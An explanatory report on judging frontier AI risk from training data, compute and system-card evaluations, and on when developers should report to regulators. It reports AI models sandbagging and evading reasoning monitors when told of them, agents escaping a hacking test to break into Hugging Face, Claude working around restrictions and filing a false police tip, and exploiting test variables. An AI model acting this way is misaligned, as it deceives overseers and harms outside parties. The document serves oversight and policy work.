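Reinforcement learning can use much less computation than pre-training. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much computation as its pre-training. The paper also found that some methods of reinforcement learning level off at a lower score than others, however much computation a developer adds. An assessor would therefore need to know which method the developer used, as well as which problems the model was trained on.

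*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of which abilities depend most on these later stages. It compares models straight after pre-training with the best models that developers had trained further. The pre-trained models scored close to the others on a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and following instructions. A list of pre-training data is therefore a better guide to what a model knows than to how well it reasons.

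Synthetic data can also add skills that its description doesn't suggest. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated everyday requests. A student model trained on these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, although the researchers had removed anything about counting or spelling. A truthful summary would have described the data as general instructions and answers.

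After training, a developer can connect the model to tools such as web search, which give it information from outside the training data. The developer or a user can also let the model use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. By the same formula as for random samples, a model with a 2% success rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked, which is often easy for a software attack and much harder for a laboratory procedure.

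*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates by using more computation to answer. The saving will vary by task. All the rules the paper reviewed that set computing thresholds count the computation used for training, and none imposes duties based on the computation used for answers.

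### What training compute adds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It predicts average performance quite well, because average loss on text falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute.

Specific skills are much less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) showed predictable improvement as the loss fell. On others, performance got worse, jumped suddenly or followed no trend. Changing only the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

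Some researchers are more optimistic. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, as long as their training data is the same. That helps a developer comparing its own models, but an assessor comparing two companies' models can't assume they were trained on the same data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of about two percentage points, but its method uses the loss on individual tokens, which is far more detailed than the single compute figure a developer might disclose.

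Compute may be more useful for estimating the best score that a model could reach. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used results from thousands of open models on six standard tests and fitted a curve for each test:

ceiling = y₀ + L ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here C is the compute used for pre-training, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is the most that extra compute can add, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. The researchers chose the curve so that about 98% of models would score below it. At 10²⁴ operations, this ceiling was 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard mathematics.

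They then checked whether curves fitted to older models also held for newer ones. For four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so an assessor using an old curve would have underestimated new models with the same compute. None of the six tests measures a dangerous ability such as helping to make a weapon, and assuming that such an ability follows one of the steadier curves would be risky.

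A compute figure can still help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but the regulator needs evaluations to find out what those models can do.

### Sound and unsound inferences

These inferences are reasonable:

- The data includes detailed material on a hazardous subject, so the model may know the subject, and someone should test a version without safeguards.
- The developer removed such material and tests confirm the gap, so the model probably knows less without outside help and is harder to retrain.
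- The data includes flawed or malicious examples, so testers should try prompts that resemble them.
- Another model generated some of the data, so the assessor should ask how that model behaved in tests.

These are not:

- The data list includes no hazardous material, so the model can't help with a hazardous task.
- The data looks harmless, so the model will behave well.
- Suspicious documents make up less than a millionth of the data, so they had no effect.
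- Two models learned from the same data, so they pose the same risk.
- The training compute is below a legal threshold, so the model's abilities are below a dangerous level.

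## Checking the safety evidence in technical papers and system cards

Most outsiders know a model's evaluations only through the developer's system card or technical paper. A safety claim there may be a single sentence based on many pages of tests, for example that the model falls short of a threshold for biological weapons. The assessor has to work out whether those tests would have come out differently if the claim were false.

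Ten questions help, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly is the claim, and what result would have contradicted it?
2. Which version of the model did the testers use?
3. What was the task, and how does it relate to real harm?
4. How hard did the testers try to bring out the model's full ability?
5. How well do people do on the same task?
6. How many questions and attempts were there?
7. How did the testers turn answers into a score?
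8. Could the model have learned the answers in training?
9. Were the safeguards on or off?
10. Who ran the test, and who judged the result?

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, turns most of these questions into precise requirements. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat (3), its construction and scoring (9), elicitation (3), the model's results (3), the comparison with people or another baseline (5) and the interpretation (5). A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, the minimum for one criterion is to state how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, the report must also explain how the questions were chosen to earn the full point.

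STREAM counts only information in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the test's original paper. It also grades the reporting rather than the test, so a clear account of a badly designed test could earn full marks. STREAM warns against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of those designers later graded the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies could object. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. At least one card partly met 16 of the 23, but only eight of those in full. Individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable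 criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google's.

The three cards were among the most detailed of their time, but none gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar comparison that also covers cybersecurity, with notes on the tools and test environments that companies described.

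### The claim, the version and the task

A claim that a model "does not pose a serious biological risk" is too vague to test. STREAM asks developers to name the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the help the model might give. In its worked example, the attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The meaning of the scores is also set in advance, so a developer can't see the score first and then choose a threshold that the model misses. A score below 60%, the average for human novices, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has that skill.

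Some thresholds are little more than informed guesses. OpenAI introduces three new biology tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and says that setting a threshold for each was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the thresholds as it learns more. This is a reasonable way to start, but if a later card raises a threshold, an assessor should check how close the latest model had come to the old threshold.

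Even a carefully written system card can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. In the summary of its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. Two pages later it explains that people working with the model generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, and that several automated scores also came from that version. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts partly because testers found it weak at planning and at producing new ideas, but the company suspects that the helpful-only version was somewhat weaker in these respects than the final model. It says this modestly lowers its confidence in the conclusion.

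Outside testers can be more exact about what they tested. In a report on two pre-release checkpoints, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio says it ran its question-and-answer tests on the more recent one and gives the reasoning setting it used.

An assessor should then ask what success on a test would mean outside it. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening systems and assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to retire the test because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus, so passing or failing it is weak evidence of what a model can do.

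Readers often can't judge the task at all without an example question. The Opus 4 card included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a project.

### Elicitation and the human comparison

A model's score depends on its prompts, its tools, the number of attempts and the time it has to reason. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the values of others and designs new sequences. People had two to three hours for this task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that a million tokens cost $50, while a specialist researcher earns about $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that the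 people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

Anthropic's own results partly support this objection. The company also ran a version of the task with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Since the budget and the information changed together, readers can't tell how much each one helped. Scores at several budgets, with everything else the same, would let readers separate the two effects.

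A low score can also come from a bug in the test's code. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, includes debugging and experiments on elicitation as steps in running any automated evaluation.

Even a well-elicited score means little without a comparison. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

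It also matters which people a model is compared with. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers problems in laboratory work, and the 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its benchmark, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra about 56%, so both exceed both benchmarks, but a model that scored 25% would exceed only Anthropic's. For another of its tests, OpenAI calculated the 80th percentile from only 12 experts, so its threshold depends heavily on the scores of two or three people.

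### What 60 failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 60 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A model that succeeds 4.9% of the time would still fail all 60 attempts in one such test out of 20. Over 100,000 attempts, it would succeed about 4,900 times. That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, because the true rate could well be zero. But a result of no successes in 60 attempts doesn't rule out thousands of successes once a model has many users.

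When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the true success rate. Testers would need about 3,000 failures without a success to bring that limit down to 0.1%, and even that rate would allow 100 successes in 100,000 attempts. Large samples are practical for short questions but not for tasks that take hours. Anthropic ran each model eight times on the RNA task. If no run reached a certain level, the true rate of reaching it could still be as high as 31%.

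The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real users' attempts. Sixty attempts with one prompt show little about what a determined attacker could do with a better one. The number of real attempts also depends on the type of danger. A popular service might well receive 100,000 requests for help with hacking, but it would receive far fewer for help with growing a virus.

### Scoring and overlap with training data

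The same model can score differently on different forms of a test. For the o3 card, OpenAI used a form of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on the form it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier form, which would have hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI has since adopted the harder form and used it for GPT-6 Astra.

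An average score can hide a model's best result. The higher of Anthropic's two benchmarks for the RNA task requires the model's average score to beat the best human. Mythos 5.1 made better predictions than the best human in one of its eight runs, but a single run can't meet that benchmark. The average is the right figure for typical use, and the maximum is the right figure for an attacker who can make many attempts, so a system card should give both.

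An assessor also needs to know whether the model could have remembered the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspects that the model's memory inflated the score. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff, so its results are much better evidence of skill than the perfect score. On that version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

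The test environment can also reveal answers. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some interim versions of the model noticed a variable whose name included "single_true" and inferred that only one candidate would bind. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. It found the problem by reading transcripts, which outsiders seldom see.

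### Safeguards and testers

Whether a model should be tested with its safeguards on depends on the claim being tested. To find out what the underlying model can do, testers need answers, not refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons, well below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. These scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and six wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Someone who saw only the 63.33% score could mistake the model's training to refuse for a lack of knowledge.

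Testing a helpful-only version avoids much, but not all, of this problem. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, a helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI used the higher score, which is sensible when estimating the most a model can do.

If the claim is that the *product* is safe, testers should leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research group GovAI, recommends that developers report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk. Developers should also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a filter that blocks every biology question would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

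Finally, an assessor should check who ran each test and who interpreted the result. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, graded the answers to Anthropic's RNA task, but Anthropic decided what the results implied about weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it gave outside testers access for other risks. OpenAI did include results from SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and a helpful-only version. An assessor should still look for a report by the tester itself, since the developer chooses what goes into its card.

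### Why it is easier to show that a model can do something

If a model solves a hard problem that it has not seen before, it has the ability to solve it, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure can have many causes besides a lack of ability, including a poor prompt, too little time, a refusal, a broken test or bad luck, and better elicitation can turn it into a success. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

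The ability that a test measures is rarely the one that worries people. A high score on virology questions, for example, doesn't show that a novice using the model could produce a virus. When a test is much easier than the real task, a pass is weak evidence of danger, and a failure despite thorough elicitation is fairly strong evidence of safety. OpenAI reasons this way about the protein test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. The model gets about half of the measurements and has to predict the rest, which is simpler than designing something new, so a low score suggests that it would struggle with the harder task.

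To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer should choose an easy task that requires the ability and try hard to help the model succeed. Failure on a very difficult test is much less reassuring, because a dangerous model might fail it too.

### Evaluation awareness

All this assumes that a model treats a test like any other request. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, perhaps because the scenario seems artificial or the type of question is familiar. Researchers look for signs of it in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while reasoning. OpenAI measures how often a model reasons there about how it will be graded or monitored. This measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

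A model's awareness that it is being tested does little to weaken a high score on a difficult task, because knowing about the test doesn't supply the answer. It weakens evidence that the model is honest or follows rules much more, since the model could behave differently when it believes that nobody is checking. Similarly, a driving test can show that a candidate is able to park, but not whether they keep to the speed limit when there is no examiner in the car.

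In one experiment, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to take a planted opportunity to misbehave. When nobody had mentioned monitoring, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every case. When testers told the model about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor with access to everything, including the model's actions, still caught every case.

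Awareness of being tested can also weaken evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do this on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also said to avoid detection, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

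The models were following instructions, so the experiment shows only that they can sandbag. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but this result is less reassuring because Anthropic also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what it writes while reasoning.

An assessor should check how often a model appeared to recognise a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. System cards are also worth rereading after publication because developers may revise them. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

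### Three 2026 cards on biological weapons

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Mythos 5.1 (September) and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra (September) reach similar conclusions about chemical and biological weapons. In each, the developer accepts that the model may help novices make known weapons but concludes that it falls short of a higher threshold, which concerns experts and new weapons. The table compares how Anthropic and OpenAI reached that conclusion in September.

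| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher threshold** | "CB-2": the model can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon | "Critical": the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person |
| **Stated conclusion** | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | "does not need to be treated as Critical" |
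| **Main evidence** | Weaknesses that people found while working with the model | Scores below the threshold on all four current automated tests |
| **Version tested** | An earlier helpful-only version for work with people; the final version for automated tests of this threshold | The ordinary model, plus a helpful-only version on several tests |
| **Main weakness** | Few experts, and a version that may have been weaker than the final one | Preliminary thresholds, and tests of prediction only |

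A reader could easily misjudge Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by comparing whether they passed one pair of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used data from Dyno to test whether a model can predict if altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 no measured examples of these variants and set its benchmark at the performance of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. Mythos 5.1 passed. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 measured examples and set its threshold at 0.600, on a scale where ESM-2 scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold. Both models beat ESM-2, but a reader can't tell which is better because the tasks and scales differ.

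Mythos 5.1 also passed the lower of the two benchmarks on the RNA task, so Anthropic's automated tests, which it treats only as early indicators, do not show that the model is below CB-2. Anthropic's conclusion depends mainly on human observations. People reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, offered overoptimistic plans until challenged, and sometimes gave doses and yields that proved to be guesses. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading expert.

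The same card also contains some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. In a 16-hour exercise, five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert on language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That matters because CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, though five teams are a small sample and the exercise did not involve making a weapon.

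*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but objects that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. Of the three who assessed the model's help with chemistry, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a score of 0.

OpenAI's evidence is more precise and its conclusion is easier to check, because readers can compare four scores with four thresholds. But all four tests measure how well the model predicts biological data, while OpenAI names creative thinking as one of the main obstacles to making a new weapon. Anthropic's evidence is closer to the real task because its testers examined the model's ideas, which they found weak.

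In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic judged that the model "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk". Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed. This saves effort, but the conclusion can be no firmer than the one about the earlier model. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. "Below CB-2" in the Opus 5 card therefore does not mean harmless. Repeated comparisons could also miss a series of small improvements that together cross a threshold.

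### Why developers leave out test details

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns of attention hazards as well as the danger of printing laboratory procedures. An attention hazard arises when a report makes people aware of a way to misuse AI that they might not have considered. The Forum proposes three tiers of reporting, with some information for the public and more for narrower audiences.

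Developers may have other reasons for leaving out details. If they publish test questions, future models may be trained on them. Describing how testers elicited a model's capabilities could help attackers do the same, or give competitors commercially valuable information. Companies also write these reports quickly, often to meet a product launch date.

Most of these problems have partial solutions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample question with the name of the virus and the laboratory steps blacked out, but readers can still see how long and technical a good answer has to be. Publishing one question also spoils much less of a test than publishing all of them. For details too sensitive to print, STREAM accepts a statement in the card from an independent body that has seen them, such as a government AI institute. Readers still have to trust that body's judgement and its independence from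 the developer.

Security is a much weaker explanation for why none of the three 2025 cards stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A sentence such as "we would have reached a different decision if most experts had rated the model 3 or higher" would not help an attacker. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* offers a more sympathetic explanation, that developers weigh many kinds of evidence together and don't want to commit to a fixed rule. It suggests that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance and remain free to revise it. Readers could then see when a developer had changed its mind and ask why.

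## Deciding what to ask for before release and when

A system card could meet every STREAM criterion and still reach outsiders too late for them to act on it. Governments and evaluators can ask for information earlier, but early information is less complete and more likely to mislead. They have to decide what to request at each stage and which events should require a developer to report.

### Who knew what in three 2026 events

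In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives these dates:

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| **Around May 26** | Agents in OpenAI's research environment reached the internet against the rules | One internal team |
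| **June 27** | A security alert led staff to the hacking test, and they advised that it could continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| **July 5** | After a second alert, OpenAI took a compromised system offline; it resumed hacking tests on July 7 | Incident responders, though their leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other |
| **July 11–13** | The models broke into Hugging Face | Not OpenAI, which made the connection a week later |
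| **July 16** | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| **July 20** | OpenAI linked the attack to its own models and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| **July 21** | OpenAI published its first account | The public |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If OpenAI had reported them in May, a government testing body could have learned, more than six weeks before the break-in, that OpenAI's agents were getting past restrictions. The report would not have warned Hugging Face of the attack, which nobody foresaw.

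OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the two models involved as a "pre-release model". A week later, it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A rule that required a report only at release would not have covered the model.

Outsiders had little information about the attack at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on July 24 that neither company had given its exact date. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) points out that OpenAI also disclosed it to the AI Office. A regulator can receive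 a confidential notice without members of parliament hearing of it, so Benifei's complaint may apply more to the Parliament than to the AI Office.

The second event involved Anthropic's Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on October 9, 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

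In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, so its system card was nine months old when this happened.

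In the third event, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

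A developer that shelves a model after it fails safety tests may publish no system card for it, so outsiders may know least about the models that did worst. Although shelving the model suggests that the safety process worked, a regulator would still want to see the failed tests and to know whether staff kept using the model and what the company changed before releasing the next one.

### What to ask for at each point

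At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including "before and during training" where appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could disclose before training starts. The first row of the table follows that list, and the other rows apply the same approach to later stages.

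| Point | What to ask for | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Start and end dates; expected computation; kinds of data; expected abilities and nearness to any capability threshold; plans for monitoring; the computing clusters and their security; who will test the model and for how long | Reserve evaluators' time; check whether the figures fit together |
| **During development** | Early signs of dangerous abilities; unexpected behaviour in training; major changes to the plan; which snapshot each result came from | Ask for more tests while the developer can still change the training |
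| **Before internal use** | What the model can reach and do without approval; which safeguards are on; who watches it; what would make staff stop it | Judge the risk inside the company, including theft of the weights |
| **Before release** | Full test results; differences between the tested and final versions; unresolved incidents; who will get the model first | Repeat important tests and raise objections before the public has the model |

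The first row includes when training will end, so that evaluators can have people and equipment ready. It includes what is in the dataset, because a lot of biological sequence data is a reason to plan biology tests. It includes the promised testing time so that outsiders can hold the company to it, for example if the company promised evaluators six weeks and gave them one.

The figures are also useful together, because an error in one may not fit the others. Computing capacity gives a simple check:

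operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer expects to use 40% of that capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer has declared a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that is only about a sixth of the total. The rest may be for smaller experiments, serving customers, or a second model that the developer didn't mention. The regulator can't tell which from this calculation, but can ask the developer what the remaining operations are for.

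Belfield takes three objections seriously: the burden on companies, commercial secrecy and the risk of helping attackers. The burden should be small because companies already need this information to plan an expensive training run. Developers also cite the other two concerns when they withhold information from the public. Belfield would weigh these two concerns against the public benefit and give the most sensitive details only to governments. For example, a company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments and tell only its government which measures it uses. Hiding the location of a very large cluster may achieve less, because its power supply is often visible in satellite images.

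The July event suggests several requests for the later stages. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions outsiders asked afterwards, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how quickly OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A regulator could ask for much of this information before a risky test begins. It could also ask who has the authority to stop the test and what would oblige them to. On June 27, the on-call staff had to make that judgement during the incident.

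### Reporting early signs in zones

Developers often report a dangerous ability only after a model has it. Pistillo and Stix propose reporting the simpler skills that come first, which they call precursory capabilities. Their proposal works like this:

1. Developers and governments agree on a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.
2. They work backwards to the skills a model would need to get there. A thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, and before that must be able to handle tools. Pistillo and Stix call these "but for" skills, because the final act is impossible without them.
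3. They arrange the skills in zones, so that each zone depends on the ones before it and lies closer to the red line.
4. Developers test for these skills throughout development and report each one when they first find it.
5. A government AI safety institute receives the reports, protects them more strictly as they approach the red line, and alerts institutes abroad that can keep them secure.

Pistillo and Stix illustrate the zones with scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. A developer might, for example, test a new model against those zones every month and plan to release it in October.

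In March, the model can reason that other people can affect it. This is an early zone, so the developer files a short notice. In May, the model can reason about the exact oversight it is under and about pursuing a goal covertly. In June, it reasons that it is less likely to achieve its goal if people discover it, and that it would need to undermine their oversight. The institute now limits the file to staff with security clearance and asks to test the model itself. In August, the model hides an ability during a test. The next zone is doing such things under strong oversight, and the last is gaming evaluations without anyone noticing.

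If the developer had to report only at the red line, the institute would still have heard nothing by August. With zones, the institute gets a report in March and has five months to prepare tests and discuss safeguards. The March report should also be easier to file, because it gives the developer no reason to delay the model.

The proposal dates from 2024, and some of its steps now need to be divided more finely. GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed when OpenAI told it to, so it arguably has one of the skills that Pistillo and Stix placed fairly close to the red line. A more useful scale would distinguish a model that can hide an ability when told to from one that does so unprompted.

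It is also hard to be sure that a skill is necessary for a dangerous ability. A model might reach the ability by a route that nobody listed, or pass through several zones between two tests. In either case, the absence of early reports would be falsely reassuring. Agreed signs would still have an advantage over case-by-case judgement. If "reaches the internet against restrictions" had been on a list in May, OpenAI's internal team could have reported what it saw without first working out what it meant.

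### Which event should trigger a report

Release is the easiest trigger to enforce, because anyone can see that a company has launched a model. The number of users also jumps then, and a developer eager to launch has a strong reason to supply the required documents.

Relying on developers' eagerness to launch also causes problems. A safety report that can delay a launch has to be finished by launch day, however hard the work turns out to be, so safety researchers may rush to write it when they could be running another test. Developers also use their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and someone could steal the weights at any time after training. A release rule can obscure these risks by giving the impression that a model is harmless until customers get it. If the rules become too burdensome, a company might keep a strong model to itself for longer.

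Duties that begin at release also leave legal doubt about earlier events. EU incident duties begin once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the AI Act's research and testing exemption applies when a model escapes a test.

Making internal use the trigger would require the report earlier, but internal use is harder to define. A developer may produce many snapshots, and staff may try some of them for an afternoon. If every snapshot needed a report first, the rush would happen earlier and more often. Companies would also resist describing models they hadn't announced. And if "use" excluded testing, the rule would have missed the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first warning signs appeared even earlier, during training runs in May.

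A calendar trigger requires a developer to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, on all its significant models, including unreleased ones. No launch depends on the report, so there is less reason to rush it. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, supports periodic reporting for this reason. Companies could also leave out brief experiments and still cover any model that had been in use for weeks.

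The drawback is that the latest report may describe last quarter's model. Relying on that report is reasonable if models improve gradually and developers keep their safeguards ahead of them, but risky if abilities jump. Developers could stay ahead by, for example, making safeguards strong enough for any model they expect to have within six months. A report covering April to June might also have arrived after the July break-in.

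A capability trigger requires a report when a model shows a listed sign, such as one of Pistillo and Stix's precursory skills, and a similar rule can cover incidents. A capability trigger is the fastest option when it works, but Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. They also object to rules that apply only once someone has established that a model was deceptive or that catastrophic risk has risen, because establishing this may require a report.

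The developer must also notice the sign. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", and promised a framework.

The next table applies each trigger to the three events of 2026.

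| | Release | Start of internal use | End of each quarter | Listed sign or incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's prototype (July)** | No report, because OpenAI never planned a release | A report, if testing counts as use | The May and June signs, perhaps too late | A notice in May or June, if staff recognised a sign |
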